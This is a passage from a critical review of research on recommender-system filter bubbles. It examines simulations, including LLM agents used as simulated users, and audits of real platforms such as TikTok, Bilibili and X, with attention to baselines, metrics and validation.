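The measure can also mislead in the other direction. In the 2025 version, the LightGCN recommender recommended only the 20 most popular categories. At full adoption, every simulated purchase therefore came from those 20 categories, yet the individual Gini coefficient fell by 11%, which counted as a gain in diversity. The coefficient can fall in this way because repeated draws from a short list can spread purchases quite evenly. For example, 200 purchases drawn at random from 20 equally likely categories would typically give a Gini coefficient of only about 0.17.

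Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem in one case. When SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini coefficient on Last.fm, users were dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already knew, and the researchers warn against calling that exploration. The same caution applies to the other recommenders unless a count of new items shows otherwise. In an appendix, the researchers plot how many items individual users covered at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8, but they don't use these plots in their discussion.

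A fairer test would count the different items in each user's most recent purchases (say, the last 50) and subtract the count for the same user in the same month at zero adoption. Fixing the number of purchases removes the effect of longer histories, and the subtraction removes any narrowing that happens without recommendations. The code is public, so other researchers could add this measure.

### The baseline in the end-of-run comparison

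Comparing the runs at their end is a sounder way to judge the recommender's influence than following the trend over time, despite what Barlacchi and colleagues conclude. All runs on a dataset start from the same real histories, and each user makes the same number of purchases in every run, so differences in history length can't explain why the results vary with adoption. But the comparison measures only evenness, and its baseline is a rule that the modellers wrote.

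The baseline matters just as much in *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026), which similarly simulated visits to restaurants, shops and other venues in New York. The simulation started from the records of 1,083 people and used the same kind of adoption rate. Full adoption of a recommender called MultiVAE lowered the average individual Gini coefficient from about 0.2 to 0.09 but raised the collective one by about 47%, to 0.7.

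Without the recommender, each simulated person tries a new venue with probability 0.6 × S^−0.21, where S is the number of venues they have already visited. Someone who has visited 100 venues explores 23% of the time. Otherwise they return to an old venue, with a probability proportional to their past visits to it, so they tend to keep the same favourites. Because this baseline relies on habit, a recommender that offers a list of alternatives will easily make visits look more varied. Data on how people move around support this rule, while the Amazon and Last.fm rule lacks such support. But the data describe movement in general, and real people who stopped using recommendations might look for new places in other ways.

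### Demand across the whole community

The collective results give stronger evidence that recommenders have an effect. On Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient generally rose with adoption. Under SpectralCF, it rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. A coefficient of 0.71 would result if 420 of the 1,448 categories shared all purchases equally, and 0.95 would result if only 72 did.

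Barlacchi and colleagues also compared a sample of categories at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8 under SpectralCF. Coffee, the most popular, gained 36% more purchases at the higher rate. All the others in the sample lost purchases, and electrical outlets lost 86%.

The collective measure covers the whole catalogue, including items that nobody has bought, so it avoids the new-item problem that affects the individual measure. The first purchase of such an item makes the distribution more equal. On Amazon, early concentration is also faster at higher adoption rates, and that difference can reasonably be attributed to the recommender.

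It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from feedback. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR concentrated Amazon demand most sharply, and they were also the three that recommended less than a tenth of the catalogue before the simulation began. SpectralCF's recommendations covered only about 25 categories. A recommender with such a narrow range would concentrate purchases even if it never retrained. A run without retraining would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of this initial narrowness, but Barlacchi and colleagues didn't do one.

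In Fleder and Hosanagar's simplest model, feedback can leave the product most users prefer with a minority of sales. Without recommendations, users would buy a white product 70% of the time and a black one 30% of the time. They accept half of all recommendations, and the system always recommends whichever product has sold more. If white leads, its share settles at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 85%. If black gets ahead through early luck, white's share settles at 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that the second outcome occurs 27% of the time.

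Homogenisation on Amazon followed the same pattern as concentration. Under SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, the average Jaccard similarity between users more than doubled from zero to full adoption. Similarity also rose over time at every adoption rate, but longer histories probably account for some of that. Two users who each pick ten of 100 categories at random will share about one, for a similarity of roughly 0.05, but if they each pick 50, they will share about 25, for a similarity of 0.33. The difference between adoption rates in the same month is therefore better evidence of the recommender's influence than the rise over time.

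The effects were much weaker in the Last.fm data. The collective Gini coefficient changed little with the adoption rate and was often highest at intermediate rates. User similarity rose by at most about 15%, and under ItemKNN it fell slightly. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to them. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weak homogenisation to sparse data, since the 366 users spread their listening over 9,254 artists and have little in common to begin with.

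## Language models as simulated users

The formula that makes independent choices in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation takes no account of how well an item suits the user. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead read an item's description, compare it with a description of the user and pick a response. Two simulations of filter bubbles use language models as agents in this way. Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SimTok*, simulate a short-video app. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulate online shopping with a program called RecLoop. ("Information cocoon" is another name for a filter bubble.)

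### How a language model plays a user

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies profiles and memory as the two main things designers work on to make such agents behave like real users. RecLoop has both. A language model first reads a real Amazon customer's purchases, ratings and reviews, and writes a first-person profile of 200–300 words. One profile describes a customer who likes cooperative board games and has complained about the quality of a game's cards.

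In each round, the program sends the model a single prompt containing:

- the agent's profile
- its choices from the last five rounds
- descriptions of the five items on offer
- the ID numbers of those items, so that the model can't pick a product that doesn't exist.

The model replies with one number and a short reason. Every five rounds, in a reflection step, the model also reads the agent's whole history of simulated choices and summarises the agent's preferences. The program then updates the profile with this summary but keeps the original profile as an anchor.

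Reflection gives each agent its own feedback loop. Suppose Ana's profile is about board games, but she picks jigsaw puzzles in three of the first five rounds. Her updated profile describes her as liking puzzles, which makes her more likely to pick them again. Her choices would narrow somewhat even if the recommender never learned from them.

The published prompt also includes the instruction "Make decisions that are consistent with your persona and previous interactions." This instruction introduces a preference for the familiar, which in a rule-based model would be a number that the modeller could set to zero. Nobody knows how strongly the language model responds to the instruction. Running the simulation without it would show how much of the narrowing it causes.

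### Twenty agents and five videos per round

Sukiennik and colleagues gave each of 20 agents an age, a gender, a type of city, a phone price (as a sign of income) and three initial interests. In one version, each agent also has a reason for using the app, such as entertainment, information or escapism. In the other, each agent has random scores for five personality traits, including openness and extraversion.

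The catalogue has over 4,000 real videos from a Chinese platform, sorted into 21 broad categories, which divide into 55 narrower ones and then 232 very narrow ones. The agents get text about each video, such as its title and categories, instead of the video itself. In each round, an agent sees five videos, one after another. It can watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike each one, and a matrix factorisation recommender learns from the responses.

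When agents had a reason for using the app, the entropy of their video categories fell sharply in the first few rounds and then partly recovered. Satisfaction, the share of videos that got a positive response, followed the same pattern. When agents had personality scores instead, entropy fell sharply and stayed low. Satisfaction also fell, though it rebounded in the last round, possibly by chance. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that personality scores make agents more prone to filter bubbles, and that too little variety bores them.

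Both conclusions need more evidence. Twenty agents produce only 100 responses per round, so after ten rounds at least three-quarters of the videos would have no response from any agent. A recommender with so little data may make poor suggestions, which would lower satisfaction whether or not the feed was varied. Sukiennik and colleagues also report no repeat runs and no baseline with random videos.

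The agents' stated reasons show what a language model can add. One agent with an interest in history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders. An agent with a fixed list of interests couldn't narrow its interests within a topic. Another language-model agent skipped a video about a cheap phone because its profile mentioned a budget of 2,000–3,000 yuan. Real viewers might watch such a video out of curiosity, so an agent's plausible reason isn't evidence that its behaviour is realistic.

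### Why SimTok can never find most users in a bubble

Sukiennik and colleagues also count how many agents are in a filter bubble. They count an agent as in one if it has seen fewer categories than the median agent. By definition, no more than half of the agents can be below the median, however narrow their feeds become.

The following invented examples show what happens with 20 agents who each see five videos.

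| Number of categories seen | Median | Agents "in" a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 agents see five | 5 | 0% |
| 11 see five, 9 see four | 5 | 45% |
| 10 see five, 10 see four | 4.5 | 50% |
| 9 see five, 11 see four | 4 | 0% |
| All 20 agents see one | 1 | 0% |

The criterion would detect no filter bubble if every feed shrank to a single category. It is also erratic. Between the second and fourth rows, only two agents lose a category, yet the share falls from 45% to 0%. Sukiennik and colleagues report that the share rose towards the end of both versions. This shows that agents changed relative to each other, but it doesn't show that they saw less. A fixed threshold, such as the median under random selection, would avoid the problem.

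### SimTok's remedies

Sukiennik and colleagues tested whether different weights for the agents' responses could keep the feed varied.

| Weights | Watch | Like | Comment | Save | Skip | Dislike | Entropy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Low | Low |
| Simple | 1 | – | – | – | 0 | – | Moderate | Very low |
| Progressive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 | High | High |
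| Reversed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Lowest | Highest |

They recommend progressive weights, which gave both high entropy and high satisfaction. But the reversed weights made agents most satisfied when their feeds were least varied, which contradicts the idea that low variety bores them.

The negative weights also need care. Each response adds

−w × [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

to the error that the recommender tries to reduce, where w is the weight, p is the predicted probability of a positive response, and y is the label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. With a weight of 0, a skip teaches the recommender nothing. If a dislike has a weight of −1 and a label of 1, it adds log p, and the recommender reduces the error by lowering p, as intended. If the label is 0, which would be the natural choice for a dislike, it adds log(1 − p). The recommender then reduces the error by raising p,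 so it would show agents more of what they rejected. Sukiennik and colleagues don't specify the label. It matters most for the progressive weights, the only ones that make skips negative, although the high satisfaction in that run suggests that they used the right one.

The other remedy changes the share of first-round videos that match an agent's initial interests, which is 50% by default. A share of 100% led to the highest final entropy but lowered satisfaction, while 0% and 25% gave fairly high entropy and high satisfaction. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that lower shares lead to more variety, which doesn't fit their result for 100%. The setting affects only each agent's first five videos, so some of these differences could be chance.

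### Recommenders that score items and recommenders that generate codes

RecLoop has far more agents and is designed to compare two kinds of recommender. SASRec and Mamba4Rec score items by turning a user's recent purchases, in order, into a list of numbers and multiplying it by each item's own list, much as matrix factorisation does. The highest-scoring items go into the feed.

TIGER and OneRec are generative recommenders, which give each item a short sequence of codes and predict those codes one at a time, as a language model predicts words. To create the codes, a program turns an item's title and description into a list of numbers and finds the closest of, say, 256 numbered standard lists. That list's number is the first code. Each later code describes what the earlier ones missed, so the first code tends to represent a broad kind of product and later ones finer differences.

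Suppose a stapler has the codes 5, 2 and 9. If the recommender gives the first code a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 and the third 0.3, the stapler's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. If a desk lamp's first code has a probability of 0.02, the lamp's probability can't exceed 0.02, however likely its other codes are. When feedback makes a first code less likely, every product that shares it becomes less likely to be recommended.

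This could have made filter bubbles better or worse. Yang and colleagues tested it with 4,905 agents and 2,420 items from Amazon's Office Products category, and with 19,412 agents and 11,924 items from Toys and Games. The simulation ran for 15 rounds. In each round, the recommender showed every agent five items, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, chose for the agents, and the recommender retrained on those choices.

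### Less narrowing on office products, mixed results on toys

The category entropy of agents' feeds fell in most comparisons. It dropped steeply at first under SASRec and Mamba4Rec, fell more unevenly under TIGER, and partly recovered at times under OneRec. Yang and colleagues plot entropy relative to each recommender's first round, so the curves show how quickly feeds narrowed but not which recommender's feeds were most varied.

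The one reported exception is in narrow toy categories, where OneRec's relative entropy was between 1.49 and 1.57 in all 15 rounds. This can't be correct, because relative entropy is 1 in the first round by definition. The figures look like ordinary entropy calculated with natural logarithms, which for five items can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61. If so, OneRec's feeds were nearly as varied as possible from the start and stayed that way.

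Yang and colleagues also measured homogenisation as the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of agents' feeds, and calculated the Gini coefficient of how often each item appeared.

| Recommender | Type | Final similarity, Office Products | Final similarity, Toys and Games | Gini coefficient, Toys and Games, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Scores items | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
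| Mamba4Rec | Scores items | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generates codes | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generates codes | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Two feeds of five items have a similarity of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. On Office Products, two agents' feeds therefore shared, on average, nearly two items under SASRec, about one under TIGER and a little over half an item under OneRec. Randomly chosen feeds would have a similarity of about 0.001.

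The generative recommenders did better here, but even the best recommender showed nearly 5,000 agents only a tiny part of the catalogue. The final Gini coefficients on Office Products ranged from 0.966 for OneRec to 0.993 for SASRec. A coefficient of 0.966 would result if 82 of the 2,420 products shared all the places in the recommendations equally, and 0.993 if only 17 did.

On Toys and Games, the generative recommenders TIGER and OneRec had the lowest and highest final similarity between agents' feeds, respectively. OneRec's similarity rose from about 0.048 to 0.103 in the fourth round, then fell to 0.057. TIGER also concentrated feeds on the fewest toys. Feeds can draw on few toys and still differ because similarity depends heavily on a few very common items. If Mamba4Rec showed one toy to 58% of agents and filled the other places with toys that were different for almost every agent, that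 one toy would produce a similarity of about 0.037. TIGER could draw on a few hundred toys without showing any one of them to most agents.

Both generative recommenders already had Gini coefficients above 0.9 in the first round, before any agent had made a choice, so feedback didn't cause most of their concentration. SASRec's coefficient rose the most during the run, by about 0.31, but it had already started at about two-thirds of its final value. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are "generally less prone" to filter bubbles, but the evidence is much stronger on Office Products than on Toys and Games.

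### Narrowing inside the codes

Different products in a feed can all start with the same code. On Office Products, the entropy of TIGER's first, second and third codes fell by 53.6%, 40.4% and 13.4% respectively. The ten most common first codes made up 27.0% of recommended items at the start and 86.6% at the end. The entropy of OneRec's first and second codes fell less, by 18.4% and 18.9%, while that of its third codes fell by the same 13.4%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden filter bubble, in which the recommender keeps offering different products but from fewer and fewer broad kinds.

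They say the third code preserves variety, but some of that variety is unavoidable. The five items in a feed are all different, so items with the same first and second codes must have different third codes. Variety in the third code could therefore persist however much the feed narrowed.

Tokenisation, the way a program creates the codes, also affects how much recommendations narrow. Yang and colleagues compared codes based on product descriptions with codes based on who bought what. On Office Products, purchase-based codes made TIGER use fewer different code sequences but hardly affected OneRec. They suggest that purchase data group popular items together, so some narrowing is already present when the feedback loop begins. On Toys and Games, however, OneRec's finer codes narrowed less when they were based on purchases, so neither method consistently reduces narrowing.

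Larger models kept more codes in use. Yang and colleagues compared versions of OneRec with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on Toys and Games. In the last round, the largest version still used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 possible codes at the three levels, while the smallest used 63, 119 and 70.

The entropy of the largest version's codes was between 6.7 and 7.2. A single feed of five items can't have an entropy above 2.3 bits, so these figures must describe all agents' feeds combined. They show that a larger model offers the community a wider range, but not that any one agent sees more variety. The difference between model sizes was smaller on Office Products.

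### Five items and no way out

Yang and colleagues describe every agent as choosing exactly one of the five items in each round. Their published prompt also lets it choose none, but they don't report how often that happened. The agent can't search for something else, scroll further or leave the site.

Choosing only from the feed resembles an adoption rate of 1. It can cause algorithmic confounding, since Ana may pick a stapler only because the feed has no desk lamps. If every agent picks an item every time, the simulated choices outnumber the real purchases in the dataset by the end of the simulation, making up at least 58% of the training data on Office Products and 63% on Toys and Games. An agent who could search would add some choices that the recommender hadn't influenced.

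An easy comparison would be to replace the language model with a random choice from the same five items. If the recommenders still ranked in the same order, the result would depend on the recommenders and the five-item limit, and the agents' profiles, memories and reasons would hardly matter.

### How similar the agents are to people

Yang and colleagues didn't compare their agents' choices with those of real customers, and they ran each setting only once. They therefore present their results as comparisons between recommenders, not as estimates of how strong real filter bubbles are. This is sensible, but unrealistic agents could still skew the comparison in favour of one recommender.

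Simulations that use language-model agents are often poorly validated. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which several such agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people, or even another language model, whether the agents seemed believable. Most of the studies drew their conclusions from a single run. About half compared their results with outside data, but often with the wrong data for their purpose. For example, showing that agents write like real people does little to validate a simulation of how an algorithm affects users. Larooij and Törnberg want researchers to test the behaviour that drives the result, such as how people react to what they see.

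They also warn of data leakage. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, possibly including papers on filter bubbles, so an agent may reproduce a published finding instead of arriving at it independently. RecLoop prompts the model to imagine being "a user exploring a recommender system", which could make this more likely.

A lack of variety among agents is a particular problem for measuring homogenisation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews which found that language-model agents converge on an "average persona". In one experiment, players asked for between 11 and 20 points and got a bonus of 20 if they asked for exactly one less than their opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. All of RecLoop's agents are the same model with different profiles. If that model tends to choose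 certain products, thousands of agents will pick them, and the recommender will learn to show them to everyone.

Agents can also follow an instruction too literally. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, varied how active agents were supposed to be but kept their tastes the same. In one simulator, Agent4Rec, active agents looked at more pages of films and reported more satisfaction, even when nine in ten recommendations were poor. Their average satisfaction with these lists was 6.5, compared with 3.2 for inactive agents with much better lists. Real users who rate many films tend to give lower ratings. An agent like this would make a feed look more varied than a real user would, because it accepts films outside its tastes to keep browsing.

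Letting agents leave might not be enough to make them realistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) had language models write the customer's next message at various points in 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its customers. Among customers who ended up not buying, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen on average, but they still didn't lose interest in the conversations where the real customers did. Simulated users who rarely give up would also be a problem in a simulated feed, though a feed is very different from a sales chat.

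Even the layout of a profile can change how an agent behaves. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same personality to agents in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, then had them play a game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. The format changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by only one point in another. Ye and colleagues want researchers to test such variations before drawing conclusions, and to test more of them for stronger conclusions.

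### The case for using them

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can solve these problems, and that most studies have used only a few of the available methods. It cites a test covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after adjusting for measurement error. It also cites a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

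These results show that language models can hold useful information about how people respond that a hand-written formula lacks. But the results come from surveys and one-off experiments, whereas in a feedback loop a small bias can grow over 15 rounds. The interview-based agents also had far more information, from transcripts of one to two hours of conversation, while a RecLoop profile comes from about ten purchases.

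Anthis and colleagues recommend language-model agents mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding false alarms. Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical but see a similar role for them in the early stages of research. SimTok and RecLoop fit that role. For example, the idea that a recommender can narrow its codes while its products still look varied is worth testing on a real platform even if RecLoop's agents are unrealistic.

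*Mirroring Users* (2025) brought agents' preferences closer to those of real users by training language models on the users' feedback instead of relying on a prompt. Some of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed also checked agents against real behaviour. One built its agents from part of each Amazon customer's purchase history and tested whether the agents would make the remaining purchases. RecLoop's data would allow the same test, with a real later purchase hidden among the five items on offer. Researchers could also check whether choices differ as much from one agent to another as purchases do between the real customers.

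## How simulated narrowing compares with measurements on real platforms

Comparing agents' choices with real customers' purchases would show how realistic the agents are. To test the main prediction, that repeated filtering narrows what people see, researchers measure feeds on real platforms. They have looked for this narrowing in years of film ratings, the feeds of automated accounts and experiments with volunteers. As in the simulations, their findings depend heavily on what they compared the feed with.

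### Film ratings on MovieLens

Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied the rating histories of MovieLens users. They used the "tag genome", which describes a film's content by user-generated tags, to measure how similar films were. They then split each history into blocks of ten consecutive ratings and compared the variety of films at the beginning and the end.

The MovieLens study left out each user's first 15 ratings and the three months that followed. It excluded the first 15 because MovieLens itself suggests those films to learn a new user's taste. Users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed the Following Group, and users who never took any formed the Ignoring Group.

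Both groups of MovieLens users rated a narrower range of films over time, but the Following Group's range narrowed less. The films that MovieLens recommended also became more alike. IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation algorithms* describes the effects as slight and reports that the site's data included 20 million ratings from 217,267 users.

The Ignoring Group is the real-world counterpart of a simulation run at zero adoption. Variety fell in this group, as it did in Barlacchi and colleagues' runs, so without this comparison researchers would have attributed all of the narrowing to the recommender. But Aridor and colleagues built their model of risk-averse users to explain this result, so the match isn't independent support for the model.

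Users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with. The design would also miss any narrowing in the first three months, and simulated feeds often narrow fastest at the start.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) splits 3,820 shoppers into the same two groups and measures the variety of what the site recommended to them. Variety fell most for the shoppers who followed recommendations. Across all shoppers it fell by only 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on which of the paper's two starting figures is right. The p-value is about 6 in 100 billion, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance, but it is hard to believe any shopper would notice it.

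### Bots that choose whom to follow

Automated accounts avoid self-selection because the researcher decides how each one behaves. In *Endogenetic structure of filter bubble in social networks*, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran 128 bots on the Chinese microblogging site Weibo for at least two months each. Half of the design covered entertainment and half covered science and technology.

Each bot started by following two or three accounts that posted mostly on its topic. Every few hours it looked at the latest 50 messages. A selective bot picked out the messages on its topic, chose a repost among them at random and followed the account it came from. A random bot did the same but ignored the topic. Each bot stopped once it followed 150 accounts.

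At the start, 77% of messages in the entertainment bots' feeds were on topic. By the end, the share was 64% for selective bots and 19% for random ones. The selective bots' feed had become more varied than it was at the start, but it was much narrower than the random bots' feed. The science bots started at 50% and ended far lower, with little difference between selective and random bots.

The accounts the bots followed help explain the difference. About 85% of the accounts followed by selective entertainment bots were mainly about entertainment, but only 35% of those followed by selective science bots were mainly about science. In Gottron and Schwagereit's 2016 simulation, the sender is always a good guide to the content. On Weibo, the sender seems to be a much better guide for entertainment than for science, so a filter that selects by author would probably narrow the two kinds of feed to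 different degrees.

Min and colleagues sorted all messages by time to keep Weibo's own ranking out of the experiment. The experiment therefore tests the idea, also found in Törnberg's model, that people's choices about whom to connect with can narrow what they see without any algorithm. It can't show what a learning filter would add.

### Fewer categories on Bilibili

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users on a real platform's recommendation algorithm. They recorded two people browsing a total of 1,719 short videos and had a program interview them about their habits. They then trained a language model that can process images to imitate how long each person watched a video, and ran the two resulting agents on new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili.

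The researchers counted the different categories in each run of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, the count had fallen by 20% for one agent, Persona A, and by 40% for the other, Persona B.

The simulations predict this pattern, and here it appears on a live service with its real algorithm. But Zhao and colleagues describe no control account, such as one that watches each video for a random time. A platform has no data on a new user and may start with a deliberately broad mix, so some fall is likely under any personalisation. With one agent per person, the gap between 20% and 40% is also weak evidence of which viewing habits lead to more narrowing.

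The agents also imitated real users unevenly. Persona B's real counterpart watched a video for 22 seconds on average, and the agent's predictions were off by an average of 19 seconds, almost exactly the same error as a language model without the training. Its errors relative to viewing time did shrink considerably.

### Bubble Escape Potential

A narrow feed is less of a worry if it widens as soon as the user wants something else. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, proposed a measure of this called Bubble Escape Potential (BEP). They simulated 200 language-model users twice, once with instructions to explore beyond their tastes and once with instructions to rely on the recommender. For each round t,

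BEP(t) = categories shown to the exploring users / categories shown to the passive users,

where each total adds up the number of different categories per user. The final score is the average over eight rounds. A low score is supposed to mean that exploring achieves little, and so that the bubble is severe.

On MovieLens data, an accurate recommender called TiCoSeRec scored 1.24 and random recommendation scored 1.35. Feng and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes escape harder. But a random recommender can't respond to anything a user does, so its score should be 1 if both groups looked at equally many films. The exploring users, whose activity was set to the maximum, probably paged through more of the list. If so, the measure reflects both how far a feed adapts and how long people browse.

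Feng and colleagues also found that replacing 30% of the recommendations with random items lowered BEP slightly, and they conclude that mild randomness doesn't help. But BEP is a ratio, so it can fall even when everyone's feed gets wider. If exploring users see 12 categories and passive users see 8, BEP is 12/8 = 1.5. If random items add two categories for both groups, BEP drops to 14/10 = 1.4.

Zhao and colleagues kept the name but changed the formula, and applied it to live platforms. An agent browses for 400 videos in character and then for 400 more with its habits reversed, so that it hurries past what it would have watched longest. If P is the mix of categories in the first phase, Q the mix in the second and M the average of the two, then

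BEP = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

BEP is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two mixes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. If Ana's feed went from 80% football and 20% cooking to 40% football and 60% cooking, BEP would be 0.12.

| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin (TikTok's Chinese version) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
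| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

This formula makes BEP a measure of whether a feed changes, not whether it widens. A feed that switched from only football to only cooking would get the top score. Persona A's feed on Bilibili changed in a milder way. Comedy fell from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25% and music videos replaced much of it, but the ten most common categories made up about 51% of the feed in both phases.

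Low scores are also hard to interpret, because two samples from an unchanged feed differ by chance. By a rough calculation, with 400 videos per phase, chance alone would give a BEP of about 0.03 for 30 equally common categories and 0.09 for 100. So Douyin's 0.11 for Persona B might mean that the feed barely reacted. Running the agent in character for both phases would have shown how much of each score is due to chance.

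### A control account on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did use control accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Their automated TikTok accounts searched for one topic and watched 25 of the results. They then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest, while control accounts skipped everything.

| Topic | On-topic videos, interested account | On-topic videos, control account | Relapses after skipping, out of five runs |
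|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 |

The share of on-topic videos is a similar measure to core share, the fraction of messages within an agent's core interest, and the gap from the control account is good evidence that the filter narrowed the feed. The feed narrowed less than in the 2016 simulation, where core share levelled off at about 73% on average and 87% for the best-connected agents. The TikTok accounts had the strongest possible preference, and TikTok has plenty of cooking videos. The filter may have narrowed the feed less because it reserves space for other material or hadn't finished learning after 200 videos. The program that classified the videos also missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true share may have been nearer 54%.

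To test whether users can escape a narrowed feed, Kaplan and colleagues copied a TikTok account by replaying its viewing record from new accounts. For copies of a cooking account that kept watching cooking videos, 30.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking. The share fell to 16% for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account with no history. Gottron and Schwagereit suggested that users could retrain their filters but did not simulate this. Retraining worked fairly quickly on TikTok, but the accounts had only 200 videos of history to overcome, and a real user may have years of it.

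The last column of the table comes from a third phase, in which some accounts went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues count a relapse when such an account then got significantly more on-topic videos than one that kept skipping them. After "Not Interested", cooking and fitness relapsed in only two runs each. But any feed that responds to viewing would bring a topic back when the user starts watching it again. To show that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, they would have needed to compare these accounts with one that had no such history and started watching the topic at the same time.

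### What real people see and click on

Bots show how a filter responds to a fixed habit, but real people get bored, change their minds and close the app. In an experiment where a video platform briefly boosted celebrities' bedtime messages, Luo and colleagues came closest to testing the feedback loop on real users, because they also measured what the recommender did afterwards. Celebrity videos' share of the feed rose most, by 1.1% to 1.7%, among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, and didn't change among those who had seen the most.

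That fits a mechanism in the 2016 simulation, where a friend whose first messages fail gets few chances to correct a low score. The effect was small, since a 1.7% rise would take a topic from 10% of a feed to 10.17%. A single boost to one kind of video also can't show whether whole feeds narrow over months.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports an experiment with paying readers of a news site. Personalisation spread their clicks slightly more evenly over the site's sections, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of under 0.03 between the two groups' clicks. Barlacchi and colleagues' Amazon runs showed concentration instead, though a news site with a few sections is a very different catalogue. The experiment pooled the clicks of all readers in each group, so it doesn't show that any one reader's range grew. If Ana read only sport and Ben only politics, their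 pooled clicks would still look varied.

The Washington Post tested AI-written answers above its search results on 37,561 readers in late 2024. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the answers increased both the diversity of readers' collective attention and the amount of information they had in common. But a search responds to a question the reader has just typed, so this wasn't a test of a feed that learns from past clicks.

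*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one with posts only from accounts they followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some users.

| Type of account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
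|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The entropy of these shares, which the paper doesn't report, is 1.92 bits for the chronological feed and 1.79 for the algorithmic one. By this crude measure, the algorithm narrowed the feed a little. However, the shares are averages over all users, and the five account types don't measure the variety of subjects. A simulation found an effect in the same direction. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching to a chronological feed substantially increases the diversity of users' attention, whereas prompts to think about accuracy slightly reduce it in most runs.

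Gauthier and colleagues also found that a chronological feed isn't a clean baseline, because it can reflect earlier use of the algorithm. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and those follows remain when someone turns it off. After seven weeks, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched, although this estimate comes from a small group. The 2016 simulation can't reproduce this effect because its friendships are fixed. Models in which the platform suggests friends, such as Veider and colleagues', come closer.

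### What real people think

In the same experiment, switching the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

In most of the opinion models, the filter favours what each user already believes. X's algorithm instead showed Democrats more conservative content, raising its share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The shift in opinion is therefore evidence that a feed can influence people, but poor evidence about what happens when a feed favours what they already believe.

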